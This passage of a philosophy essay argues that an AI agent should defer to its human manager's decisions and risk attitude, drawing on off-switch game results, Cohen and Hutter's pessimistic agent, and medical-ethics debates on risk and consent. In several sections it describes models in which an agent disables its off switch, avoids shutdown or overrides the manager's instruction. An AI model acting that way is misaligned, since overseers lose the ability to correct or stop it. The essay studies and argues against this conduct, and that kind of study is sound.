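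If the agent is certain of $U$ and the manager is rational, it has no incentive either to wait or to avoid waiting. If she might make a mistake, its incentive to wait is negative. Suppose the agent knows that $U$ is 200 and thinks there is a 5% chance that she will block the fast route anyway. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × £200 = £190, £10 less than going ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot certain of the human's preferences should wait only if the human is perfectly rational. If it thinks the human might act suboptimally, they write, "it should take steps to prevent that suboptimality".

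Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and giving the toddler an off switch would indeed be irresponsible. But the model has no separate category for a competent adult who makes a choice the robot considers wrong. If the agent is sure that $k = 1$ and the manager still insists on the careful route, her instruction differs in the model from the toddler's button-pressing only in how often it happens and how much utility it loses.

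Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also cover a robot that is unsure of $U$ and a human who sometimes errs. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting someone whose answers track what is good for her. The second is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, only the second term remains.

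A designer could try to preserve the incentive by making the agent less sure of the manager's preferences than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian estimate. Extra uncertainty made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Later versions weaken the guarantee further. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human is boundedly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI system knows, and finds that a system playing optimally will sometimes avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. Limited communication between the two can even make the system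 defer less. This version is probably closer to most real tasks, since an agent that has read all the documentation for a transfer tool will usually know more about it than the manager does.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) starts from uncertainty about the world, and its agent looks much more cautious. The agent keeps a large set of world-models, each of which predicts the results of its actions, and assigns each a probability. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, say 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

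The agent takes the worst case across its models, but it still averages over outcomes within each model. Suppose it has three models of the fast route, with fault rates of 5%, 10% and 30%, and its reward falls in proportion to cost. While the 30% model is in the set, the worst expected cost of the fast route is £5,400, so the agent pays £2,000 for the careful one. Once more evidence rules out that model, the worst expected cost is the 10% model's £1,800. The agent then takes the fast route, because it was cautious about not knowing the fault rate but is risk-neutral about the fault itself.

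At each step the agent can also let a mentor, who may be a human, act in its place. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates the reward the modeled mentor would earn in the modeled world. It hands over control if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over control goes to zero.

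An agent that knew the mentor perfectly might still hand over to her, because it could be unsure about the world and expect her policy to score higher than the worst case for its own. But if it knows that the fault rate is 10% and that the manager, as mentor, would choose the careful route, it has no reason to hand over, because her policy scores £200 lower than its own. The better it knows how cautious she is, the clearer it is that consulting her would reduce its reward.

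Cohen and Hutter's coin-flip example illustrates a similar point. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which pays 1, and tails, which pays 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter suggest that we might be glad of this, since heads clearly pays more. It is less welcome if the mentor, like a manager who cares about risk, had a reason for her policy that the reward leaves out.

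Their main safety result does give the manager some protection. For a very broad class of events, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. The proof uses a world-model that matches reality until the event happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. If $\beta$ is high enough, that model stays in the set, so any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. It follows that the agent probably never does anything the mentor would never do. A manager who always refuses the fast route could therefore expect the agent to avoid it too. But this protects her less than authority over the decision would, because if she once took the fast route in similar circumstances, the theorem no longer rules it out, even if she now says no.

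### Whether authority is one more preference

A defender of the learning approach could reply that $U$ in these models leaves out the value the manager may place on making the decision herself. If being asked is worth £50 to her, then an agent that is certain of her attitude to risk still has a reason to ask, as long as asking costs less than £50. On this view, an agent that learns that people like to be in charge doesn't need a separate principle of authority.

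This reply explains much ordinary consultation, but a preference worth £50 can be outweighed by a saving of £200. For the agent to follow the manager's decision every time, the preference would have to be worth more than any possible saving, and few managers care that much about how their records move. A designer could give it that weight anyway. The agent would then defer to the manager as authority requires, but not because of anything it had learned about the manager.

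The two accounts also recommend different acts after the manager has spoken. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that $k = 1$, and thinks there is a 10% chance that her answer misrepresents her attitude. She says "take the careful route". Of every 1,000 managers like her, 990 are neutral, and 99 of those say "careful" by mistake. The other ten are cautious, and nine of them say "careful" and mean it. So given her answer, the probability that she is cautious is 9/108, or about 8%. Taking the fast route is worth 0.917 × £200 − 0.083 × £1,420, or about £65, on average. An agent that asked purely to learn should therefore disregard her instruction, but if the manager has authority, the agent should take the careful route.

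Neth uses this kind of case to separate deferring from learning. In the hotel example with a range of −10 to 90, Rob does better by booking without asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that Rob can still choose either option after hearing the answer, whereas deferring means doing what Alice decides. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would be willing to listen to her, but he would book the hotel whatever she said.

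Part of this conflict is easy to resolve. The manager's decision has authority even if she misstates it, so if she may have misspoken, the agent should ask again. If a second slip would be independent of the first, hearing "careful" again raises the probability that she means it to 45%, and under the learning account the agent should now take the careful route too. But Neth also mentions people who deceive themselves about what they want, and asking again won't correct that. If the agent thinks the manager understands the question, means her answer and is wrong about her own attitude, the two accounts still conflict.

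The learning account has a reasonable case here. If the agent's probabilities are right, overriding the 108 managers who say "careful" benefits 99 of them and saves money on average. But the case depends heavily on those probabilities. Neth points out that the off-switch game was meant to keep people safe even if designers failed to specify human preferences correctly, but once answers can mislead, safety depends on the agent's prior beliefs about those preferences, which are presumably just as hard to specify. Following the manager's decision protects against a bad prior. This practical reason for obedience would weaken if agents' priors became very good. The claim that the nine managers who meant what they said were entitled to be obeyed does not depend on how good the prior is.

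Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the human's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information about its objective. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. An agent could likewise study the manager's past decisions instead of asking her. If it only wanted to know her attitude to risk, studying those decisions could be as good as asking, or better if she tends to misreport it.

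### Free information that a cautious person may refuse

Good's theorem assumes expected utility, so it doesn't cover a manager who weights probabilities as Buchak's theory allows. Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) shows that it can be rational for such a manager to decide without looking at more evidence, even when her only aim is to choose well. Evidence can mislead her into taking a worse option than she would otherwise have taken. For an expected utility maximiser, the possible gains from looking always at least make up for this danger, but for someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, they may not.

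Suppose, for example, that a free test in the records case comes back clear one time in five. A clear result lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to 5%, and any other result raises it to 11.25%. Without the test, a manager with $k = 2$ takes the careful route. With it, she would switch to the fast route only after a clear result, when that route is only as bad as a sure cost of £18,000 × (1 − 0.95²) = £1,755.

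Before the test, then, she faces an 80% chance of paying £2,000, a 19% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying £18,000. By her own weighting, this is as bad as a sure cost of

$$18{,}000 - 0.99^2 \times 16{,}000 - 0.19^2 \times 2{,}000 \approx 2{,}246$$

pounds. Without the test she pays £2,000, so she would rather not run it. A risk-neutral manager would make the same choices after each result, but the test lowers her expected cost from £1,800 to £1,780, so she should accept it.

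Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, note that the argument assumes the person will follow the preferences she has after the evidence arrives. If she could commit herself to the careful route whatever the test showed, the free test could do no harm. They also reject Buchak's suggestion that such a person may decline evidence for practical purposes but still falls short as an enquirer. If Buchak's kind of risk avoidance is rational, they argue, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who only wants accurate beliefs. Someone who finds that absurd could take it as a reason to reject Buchak's theory.

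An agent built to share the manager's caution might avoid learning what she wants, which Neth gives as one reason uncertain agents may not defer. He thinks designers could still want such agents, because many people are sensitive to risk and might want their agents to be the same. Whether to run a free test can also depend on the manager's attitude to risk, so an agent that automatically makes every available enquiry before consulting her may already have made a choice she would have made differently.

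### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty need separating

An agent that asks only to learn has to separate its epistemic uncertainty, which enquiry could reduce, from its aleatoric uncertainty, and current methods do this poorly. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that neither of the two standard methods it tested could separate them. *Position* reports that aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic estimates, which are normally used for that purpose, and concludes that nobody can split the two kinds of uncertainty exactly. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers a split based on variance to the more common one based on entropy, partly because the entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty does not peak under complete ignorance. It also cites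 evidence that existing estimators do little better than chance when there is non-trivial real randomness, as there is in the records case.

Underestimating epistemic uncertainty is an especially worrying error for an agent that asks only when it expects to learn. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) discusses "epistemic uncertainty collapse", in which the estimate of epistemic uncertainty falls even though the training information is still limited. It cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that the estimate can become small as models get larger, even with little training data. If this also happens in the large models that run agents, which is not certain, a more powerful agent could mistake its own ignorance for chance and stop asking. Measurement may improve now that Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework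 for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, have released 13 partly synthetic datasets on which researchers can check estimates against the true values. However, they also note that no definition of the two kinds of uncertainty is universally accepted.

An agent that defers to the manager's authority can tell who should choose without separating chance from ignorance. If the fast route carries a 10% chance of an £18,000 fault and the firm would bear the loss, the choice is the manager's in either case. In this respect a rule based on authority is more robust than one based on learning, because the agent still brings her the risk even if it has mislabelled it.

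The label does affect what the agent should tell her. Suppose the agent is using the all-or-nothing tool and reports the risk as irreducible, when a £50 trial on a few records would show whether the tool works. A risk-neutral manager accepts the fast route at an expected cost of £1,800. With the trial, her expected cost would have been £50 + £200 = £250, so the wrong label raises it by £1,550. A manager with $k = 2$ pays £2,000 for the careful route, when the trial would have left her with a prospect she considers as bad as a certain cost of £430. Both managers chose sensibly between the two options they knew about, but neither knew that she could run the trial first.

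The agent should tell the manager which enquiries it has made and what others would cost, and let her decide whether to pay for them. It should also ask whether she knows anything relevant, even when it estimates that none of the uncertainty is epistemic. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* warns that users often have information the model lacks, and can make better estimates than a model that attributes all its uncertainty to chance. The agent can ask for her knowledge and her decision in the same message.

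The opposite mistake, treating chance as ignorance, usually does less harm. The agent wastes money on tests that can't help and delays the move, but the manager can stop this by choosing a route. A wrong estimate of the total risk does more damage, and the stated confidence of the agents that Lin and colleagues tested was unreliable. If the agent reports a 10% chance of a fault and the true figure is 30%, the fast route costs £5,400 on average, but the manager agreed only to a risk with an average cost of £1,800.

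## Why the principal's risk attitude should govern

Suppose the agent has made every worthwhile enquiry and correctly reports a 10% chance of an £18,000 fault. The manager is cautious, with a $k$ of 2 in her risk function, and would rather pay £2,000 for the careful route. The agent is risk-neutral and would take the fast route. They agree on every fact, so the agent needs a reason other than the facts to use her risk attitude instead of its own. Giving that reason is the fourth step of the argument for deference.

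### Three positions on choosing for someone else

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma calls the three views about choosing for someone else permissive (any rational attitude will do), required (one attitude is right for everyone, perhaps neutrality or the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable) and deferential (use the other person's attitude, or a best guess at it). For the records, they have these results:

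| View | Route for the cautious manager | Route for a risk-neutral manager |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | either | either |
| Required (neutrality) | fast | fast |
| Required (strong caution) | careful | careful |
| Deferential | careful | fast |

Intuition won't decide between them, as Thoma points out, because Buchak's and Bovens's intuitions conflict.

How people choose for each other doesn't support deference either. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu (2020), which found that what people chose for others had little connection with what they predicted those others would choose. People didn't consistently apply their own risk attitudes either. They took less risk for others than for themselves in some settings and more in others. Thoma observes that only the permissive view avoids implying that people regularly fail in their duties when they take risks for others.

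This is weak support for the permissive view, since people may well be failing. *Comparing GPs' risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients'* found that general practitioners in France were far less willing to take risks with their patients' health than with their own. One explanation it considers is that a bad result for a patient could lead to a lawsuit. A patient has no reason to welcome extra caution that only protects her doctor. Even people who try to defer may misjudge the attitude they are deferring to. *Making Decisions for Other People* (Harvey, Twyman and Harries, 2006) cites a finding that people judged others' attitudes to financial risks by their own when they could empathise with them.

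### The chooser's own responsibility

In *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, Bovens defends the permissive view by appealing to the chooser's responsibility for what happens. Bovens discusses a study by Johnson and Rehavi (2016), which found that after an attempt at vaginal birth, obstetricians performed caesareans more often on women who were not doctors than on women who were. When a birth runs into difficulty, a caesarean is often the less risky option. Its result is usually worse than a successful vaginal birth, because recovery takes longer, but better than a failed one. Bovens suggests that an obstetrician might accept the risk of waiting for herself but could say that she can't have a patient die or be injured on her watch, because a good person finds it harder to lose when gambling with someone else's welfare.

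Bovens also mentions less flattering explanations. Caesareans pay better, and a patient without medical training can't easily tell when she doesn't need one. The difference between the two groups disappears in hospitals that pay obstetricians a fixed salary, and he concedes that this favours the financial explanation. The data are therefore poor evidence that obstetricians act on this sort of conscience, though they might still be entitled to act on it.

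Bovens represents the chooser's caution by a number $\beta$. If a person's possible outcomes $x_i$ have probabilities $p_i$, the chooser values the gamble at

$$\Big(\sum_i p_i\,x_i^{\,1-\beta}\Big)^{1/(1-\beta)}$$

for any $\beta$ other than 1. At $\beta = 0$ this is the ordinary average, and a larger $\beta$ lowers the value of a gamble with widely spread outcomes. Suppose the agent has a budget of £20,000 for the move, and the outcomes are the amounts left over. The careful route leaves £18,000. The fast route leaves £20,000 with probability 0.9 and £2,000 with probability 0.1, an average of £18,200. A risk-neutral manager would take the fast route. But an agent with $\beta = 1/2$ would value it at $(0.9\sqrt{20{,}000} + 0.1\sqrt{2{,}000})^2$, or about £17,358, and would take the careful route for her. The formula contains no term for her own attitude.

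Thoma finds it unclear why the chooser's sense of responsibility should have this effect. If the problem is the distress the chooser would feel after a bad result, that distress should count as one of the outcomes, and then the choice is no longer purely on the other person's behalf. If the distress instead indicates that the chooser may pick the risk attitude, it's hard to see why the chooser may be more cautious than the other person but not bolder.

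The obstetric case itself supports deference in some circumstances. Bovens says that when the mother is a doctor, the obstetrician acts more like a fiduciary, someone entrusted with another's interests, and simply adopts her attitude to risk. He presumes that other mothers would have the same attitudes if they were fully informed. The manager is like the mother who is a doctor, since she understands the 10% chance and has said which route she prefers. Bovens's argument gives more latitude to an agent whose principal hasn't thought about the risk.

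It is also doubtful that an AI agent has this prerogative. Its attitude to risk may be a by-product of training, and the developer is the party most likely to worry about a failure the agent is responsible for. A developer's fear of blame resembles a doctor's fear of lawsuits more than the conscience Bovens has in mind. Having a rational, neutral attitude to risk does not give the agent the prerogative either. Mogensen (2022) remarks in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* that indifference to the suffering of innocent people may not be irrational, but it is unethical. An attitude to risk could likewise be rational but wrong to apply to someone else.

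### One attitude for everyone

A single required risk attitude is easiest to defend when the chooser doesn't know the other person's attitude, and Buchak proposes a cautious default for those cases. Here the agent knows that the manager is cautious, so anyone defending a required attitude has to explain why that knowledge makes no difference.

One possible explanation, which Thoma takes from Buchak's work, treats risk as a problem of fairness among a person's possible future selves. On the riskier route, one of the manager's ten equally likely future selves faces an £18,000 bill and the other nine face none. On the careful route, all ten face a bill of £2,000. Someone especially concerned for the worst-off future self would choose the careful route, just as someone especially concerned for the worst-off person might accept a smaller total to share it more evenly. In the abstract of a talk,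 Buchak (2026) again argues that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people. The principle she draws from this applies whether or not the other person's risk attitude is known.

Thoma objects that if fairness among future selves requires caution when the attitude is unknown, there must be some reason why it doesn't also require caution when the attitude is known. Otherwise, the agent would have to pay £2,000 on behalf of a manager who would gladly take the gamble. That seems wrong, and the analogy with distribution suggests why. If nine people gain at the expense of a tenth, the tenth can complain that he never shared in their good luck. But the ten possible managers are the same person, who has a chance of each of the ten futures and can say in advance whether she wants to take the gamble.

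Some writers also favour a single risk attitude because deferring to many people's attitudes can conflict with other principles of collective choice. An agent with one principal doesn't face that problem.

### From a patient's values to her attitude to risk

Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues for deference from premises that most doctors already accept. He imagines a doctor who can't tell whether a patient has "examplitis", which is mostly harmless, or "caseopathy", which is severe and disabling. A treatment cures caseopathy, does nothing for examplitis and has unpleasant side effects in everyone. Treating the patient guarantees a middling result, and withholding treatment leads to either the best result or the worst. The choice between the careful and fast routes has the same structure.

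His first premise is that doctors should defer to patients about how good or bad the possible outcomes are. If a patient would find the side effects intolerable, the doctor should treat them as very bad, even if other patients barely mind them. Makins gives two reasons for this premise:

- **Autonomy.** People have a right to make decisions for themselves where possible. When someone else has to choose for a patient, they can still respect this right by trying to make the choice she would have made. This is why the law gives weight to instructions that patients leave for a time when they can't decide, even if the instructions seem unwise.
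- **Beneficence.** Doctors should promote their patients' well-being. On the constitutive view, well-being consists in getting what one prefers. On the evidential view, it may be something else, but a person's preferences are good evidence of it because she is usually the best judge of her own life.

The second premise is that patients' preferences depend on their attitudes to risk as well as on how they value outcomes. Two patients could agree on how bad the side effects and the disease are and still disagree about the treatment. A doctor must therefore consider a patient's attitude to risk in order to approximate her choice, satisfy her preferences, or use them as evidence of what is good for her. Makins concludes that both reasons for deferring to patients' values are also reasons for deferring to their risk attitudes. He cites studies in which doctors' own risk attitudes affected the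 treatment instead.

The argument from autonomy extends to risk fairly easily if respecting someone's autonomy means choosing as she would, but the evidential argument is less straightforward. A patient knows better than her doctor how much the side effects would bother her, but not which condition she has. Her wish to avoid the gamble is evidence of what is good for her only if avoiding it is itself good for her, apart from how things turn out. Makins sees no reason to treat preferences about risks differently from preferences about outcomes, but this is the point his opponents dispute.

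### The attitudes people want to have

Makins doesn't think doctors should defer to a patient's every attitude to risk. He imagines one patient who always makes cautious choices about her health but wishes she didn't, because she knows she never takes the risks that certain benefits require. Another habitually gambles with his health and other things, and wishes he were different. Makins thinks a doctor would be deeply mistaken to defer to either attitude, because the resulting choices would be bad by the patient's own standards.

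Makins therefore revises the principle so that doctors defer to the risk attitudes that patients endorse on reflection. This fits the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's description of autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. It also fits a common view of well-being. A smoker who is trying to quit may badly want a cigarette, but satisfying the craving doesn't seem good for her, because she doesn't want to have the craving.

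Suppose the manager has told the agent that she spends too much on safety and is trying to stop. If the agent can't reach her and has to choose, the revised principle favours the fast route, even though all her past choices point to the careful one. Makins is concerned with choices that someone makes on another's behalf, so his principle doesn't imply that the agent may overrule her when she is present and asks for the careful route.

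The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published the article with several commentaries. In *Defending deference*, Makins (2023) identifies two common themes in them: whether he defers to patients too much or too little, and how doctors could find out what they need to know.

The second problem is serious because a patient may never have said that he wishes he were more cautious, and may not want to discuss it. Makins is optimistic because financial planners, management consultants and public bodies already have methods for measuring risk attitudes. But a method that measures the attitude someone has won't necessarily reveal the one she would endorse, which is what the revised principle requires.

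This view may also lead to a regress, because if a wish about one's risk attitude outranks the attitude, a wish about that wish might outrank them both. The manager might want to be bolder but wish she didn't, because she suspects she is only trying to impress her colleagues. Makins doesn't say how many levels count. A defender could answer that the agent need only consider the levels the manager has reflected on herself, which for most people won't be many.

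A more damaging objection is that the revision is paternalistic. Most people have seldom thought about their attitude to risk. If only attitudes that survive reflection deserve deference, few people's actual attitudes qualify, and a doctor gains room to act on what patients would supposedly endorse. Makins can reply that the patient's standards are still the ones that count, and that both of his imagined patients have already rejected their own attitudes. But his examples support only a narrower rule, which is to use the person's actual attitude unless she has rejected it. This rule would be safer for an AI agent to follow, because the agent wouldn't have to guess what the manager would think after reflection she has never done.

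Even the narrower rule may give too much weight to people's wishes about themselves. Kelley (2023), in *Higher-order desires, risk attitudes and respect for autonomy*, agrees that autonomy and beneficence may support deferring to someone who endorses her current risk attitude, but finds it less clear that they support acting on an attitude she merely wishes she had. A manager who wishes she were bolder is still cautious, and might lie awake over a gamble that a bolder person would take calmly.

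Other critics think Makins defers too much. *What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes?* (2023) objects that he seems to ignore that an objective measure of health might exist and conflict with what a patient prefers. It accepts that preferences should guide clinical decisions, but rejects the idea that a doctor should try to decide as if he were the patient. In his reply, Makins says that accounts that tie well-being or autonomy too closely to people's actual preferences face a familiar difficulty with preferences that seem obviously bad for the people who hold them. His original article leaves open whether doctors should act on irrational attitudes. People have a right to make unwise choices about their own care, but he says further argument is needed to show that others should make such choices for them.

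A limit on which risk attitudes are reasonable wouldn't exclude the manager's. Mogensen reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is not unreasonable, but is close to the limit. For the risk function $r(p) = p^k$, that ratio means $0.5^k = 1/6$, so $k$ is about 2.6 and the fast route is as bad as a certain cost of about £4,290. The manager's $k$ of 2 is comfortably within the limit, whereas someone who insisted on paying £10,000 to avoid the fast route would be well outside it. An objective standard of health also has no obvious counterpart here, since the agent and the manager already agree on how bad each bill would be.

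Mental illness makes it harder to say which attitudes to risk are reasonable or endorsed. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may consider her own precautions excessive, like Makins's over-cautious patient, but it isn't clear that her attitude is irrational or that a person choosing for her should ignore it. Makins's principle would set the attitude aside if she rejects it on reflection, but someone has to find out whether she does. In *Autonomy requires more curiosity less deference to risk*, Tumilty (2023) warns that relying on either reasonable or endorsed attitudes can be ethically problematic in mental health care, and recommends more curiosity about patients' preferences and an understanding of autonomy that takes relationships into account.

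Doctors also influence the choice of treatment before they defer to the patient. *Deference to patients’ risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms* (2023) points out that UK doctors must obtain consent before giving treatment, so on their own they decide only which clinically reasonable options to offer. An AI agent has similar influence. If it mentions only the careful route because it knows the manager is cautious, it has made the choice for her, even though it based that choice on her attitude.

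### If a risk attitude is only a means

Thoma raises the more basic problem that the usual reasons for deference may not apply to risk attitudes, depending on what kind of attitudes they are. Buchak regards them as ways of pursuing one's ends, whereas Stefánsson and Bradley count them among those ends.

Thoma illustrates the difference with a lucky gamble. Suppose the agent takes the fast route for the cautious manager and no fault occurs, so her records are in the new system and she has paid nothing. If her caution is only a means to her ends, she got everything she wanted, even though she would have handled the move differently. If she values avoiding the risk for its own sake, she has lost something despite the good result, because the agent exposed the firm to a 10% chance of a fault.

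The argument would hold even if the fault had occurred. The firm would have been £18,000 poorer, which the manager certainly cares about, but reasonable choices sometimes turn out badly, and the agent would still have been pursuing her ends with an attitude to risk that a reasonable person could have.

If risk attitudes are only means, Makins's argument from beneficence fails. Well-being would depend on whether a person achieves her ends, and the agent already gives each outcome the value she gives it. Thoma therefore finds it hard to see what further deference beneficence could require. Thoma also cites Nebel and Buchak (2021), who hold that when reasonable risk attitudes disagree about two gambles, it is indeterminate which gamble is better for the person, whatever her own attitude. On that account, neither the careful route nor the fast one is determinately better for the manager, so an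 agent that overrides her can't claim to be doing it for her own good.

Makins doubts that risk attitudes are only preferences about means. Weiss Goitiandia, in *Should Doctors Take More Risks When Treating Risk-Seeking Patients?*, quotes him as saying that medicine presents people with unusually concrete options. If people have preferences among options that involve risk, he suggests, their risk attitudes seem to be related to their desires. But Buchak can agree that patients prefer some risky options to others, since people have preferences about means as well as ends. Stronger evidence for Makins's view might be a patient who fully recovered but was upset to learn that her surgeon had gambled with her life. Her reaction would suggest that she cared about the chances themselves, though she might also be upset because nobody had asked her.

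The same person may have both kinds of attitude, as Thoma notes, and they would be hard to tell apart in practice. The manager may find a chance of leaking customers' data bad in itself but see a chance of an £18,000 bill as only a budgeting problem. Makins's argument would then apply to her attitude to leaks but not to her attitude to repair bills.

Autonomy might still require deference, because it could cover how people pursue their ends as well as which ends they have. Thoma's counterexample is a shopper who always picks the left of two identical lettuces. Her habit selects a means to an end, but handing her the one on the right would not be disrespectful. If risk attitudes were like this habit, autonomy would give the agent no reason to copy them.

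Attitudes to risk do seem to matter more than that. They affect choices about careers, surgery and savings, and someone may think of caution as part of who she is. The manager is also willing to give up £200 in expected value for certainty, while the shopper has no reason to care which lettuce she gets. Thoma considers the idea that risk attitudes are character traits important to a person's identity, and Murray and Buchak's (2019) proposal that they are like plans or resolutions about how to weigh good chances against bad ones.

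Neither idea quite explains why another person should adopt the attitude. A resolution puts pressure on the person who made it to act consistently, but Thoma questions whether that pressure extends to someone acting on that person's behalf. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, for example, the pressure comes from the goal of governing oneself, which doesn't seem to apply when somebody else acts. A cautious person might also want a bolder representative, such as a negotiator she hires because he will take chances when she would lose her nerve.

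Makins's revised principle handles the negotiator case well. Even if a risk attitude isn't a desire, people can have desires about which attitude others should use for them, and the negotiator should use the one his client wants. But many people may have no such desire. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* cites a survey by Arora and McHorney of just over 2,000 US patients with chronic conditions, in which 69% agreed that they preferred to leave decisions about their care to their doctor. We can't tell from this answer whether those patients wanted the doctor to copy their caution, use his own judgement about risk, or just spare them the worry.

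The case for copying the manager's risk attitude is therefore strong if she cares about the chances themselves or wants the agent to choose as she would. It is weak if her attitude is only a means to an end and she has no view about whether the agent should share it. In the records example, however, she has also told the agent which route to take.

### Authority without superior knowledge

The manager's decisions usually match her attitude to risk, but the two can conflict. Suppose she has chosen cautiously in every past case and fully endorses her caution, but this time says, "take the fast route." She understands the question and hasn't misspoken. An agent that defers to her attitude should take the careful route, because with $k$ at 2 the fast one is £1,420 worse by her own weighting, while an agent that defers to her decision should take the fast route.

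Deferring to the principal's decision seems right here, for much the same reason that Bob's doctor should not operate. On Groll's account, a competent person's decision should settle the matter, not just count as one factor in what is good for her.

It may seem odd that someone could have this kind of authority without knowing more than the agent. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that one person normally has authority over another if the other would act on the right reasons more reliably by following her directives than by using his own judgement. That describes a good doctor or tax expert, but not the manager, who can't forecast the fault any better than the agent can. If anything, Raz's condition favours the agent, which may be better at the arithmetic.

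But Raz added that superior judgement gives someone authority only where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker with an excellent record can advise people on whom to marry, but that record doesn't entitle him to choose for them. Likewise, an agent's better judgement doesn't entitle it to choose for its principal where deciding for oneself matters more.

With irreducible risk, this condition is easier to meet than it looks. People who decide for themselves sometimes get the answer wrong, so the value of letting them decide ordinarily has to outweigh the harm from their mistakes. If reason permits both routes, the manager can't get the answer wrong by choosing either, so her control over the choice doesn't have to be very valuable to justify leaving it to her. If only risk neutrality is rational, the careful route has an expected cost of £200 and her control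 must be worth at least that much, which is still a modest requirement.

The value of deciding for oneself supports Bob's authority more clearly than the manager's. Bob has to live in the body the surgeon would operate on, while the manager is choosing how to move a company's files and might be happy never to think about it again. Her authority comes more from the firm, which owns the money and has given her the job of deciding how to spend it. The agent has also accepted a task on the firm's behalf and under its control. These ordinary grounds for authority at work don't depend on whether her attitude to risk is an end, a means or part of her character.

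They also explain what can be wrong with the lucky gamble. Suppose she says "careful", but the agent takes the fast route anyway, no fault occurs, and the firm ends up £2,000 better off than if the agent had obeyed. If she wanted caution only as a means to other ends, those ends haven't suffered. The agent has still made a decision that belonged to her, just as an employee who bets the firm's money without permission had no right to do so, even if he wins and returns all of it.

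Groll's preferred explanation, which is based on sound judgement rather than authority, would also protect the manager. She understands the risk, and her attitude to it is within the range that reasonable people have, so an agent that overrode her would be treating her sound judgement as defective.

The manager has authority over the choice even if the agent disagrees with her. The agent can tell her that the fast route is £200 cheaper on average, and that the firm would probably save money over many moves by always taking it. Once she has heard this and decided, these points no longer give the agent reason to act against her. She may also delegate the choice, as many patients in Arora and McHorney's survey seemed willing to do. The agent is still following her decision when it then chooses for her, and it may use its own attitude to risk if she has delegated that too.

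The manager's authority covers only what is hers or the firm's to risk. If the fast route also carried a 10% chance of publishing customers' medical details, most of the loss would fall on the customers, so her willingness to take that chance wouldn't be enough to settle whether to take it.

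## Consent to a gamble

When the manager says "take the fast route", she tells the agent what she wants and permits it to do something it otherwise had no right to do. An agent that had studied her past decisions might already know what she wants, but if permission is something she has to give, the agent still wouldn't have it.

### What consent changes

Healey (2018) argues in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* that consent cancels a duty one person owes another. A trainee hairdresser normally owes other people a duty not to touch their hair. Someone who agrees to a haircut releases her from that duty, so she doesn't wrong him by cutting his hair. A person can want something without permitting it. The manager might want the fast route but refuse to authorise it because she has promised her finance director to stop gambling with the budget.

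Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, contrasts accounts like Healey's with others under which consent only stops someone from complaining later about an act that may still be a serious wrong. If those other accounts were right, an agent that took the fast route with the manager's agreement might still wrong the firm, even though she had lost her right to object. Her decision could then hardly settle what the agent should do.

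The manager has to decide before anyone knows whether a fault will occur, so she is consenting to a gamble. If the fault then occurs, the firm loses £18,000, but the agent has not wronged it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) gives the example of Miguel, a man with lung cancer who joins a trial of an experimental vaccine. His doctor tells him the risks she knows of and says there may be others that nobody knows of. If his ignorance of those other risks made his consent invalid, nobody could validly consent to an experimental drug.

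A good result also can't supply consent that the manager never gave. *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future* (Dougherty, 2020) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Quong's view that whether someone has waived a right depends on what she does, because this gives her more effective control over the right. On this view, if the agent takes the fast route without asking, the manager has done nothing to accept the risk, even if no fault occurs.

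Consent to a gamble also leaves some duties in place. The manager accepted a 10% chance of a fault that no one could foresee, so her consent doesn't cover a fault that occurs because the agent skipped a check. Healey adds that when a patient agrees to either of two operations, the surgeon may still owe her a duty of care to perform the one he reasonably thinks is better for her. Similarly, if the manager says either route will do, an agent that knows she is cautious should probably take the careful one.

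### The conditions of valid consent

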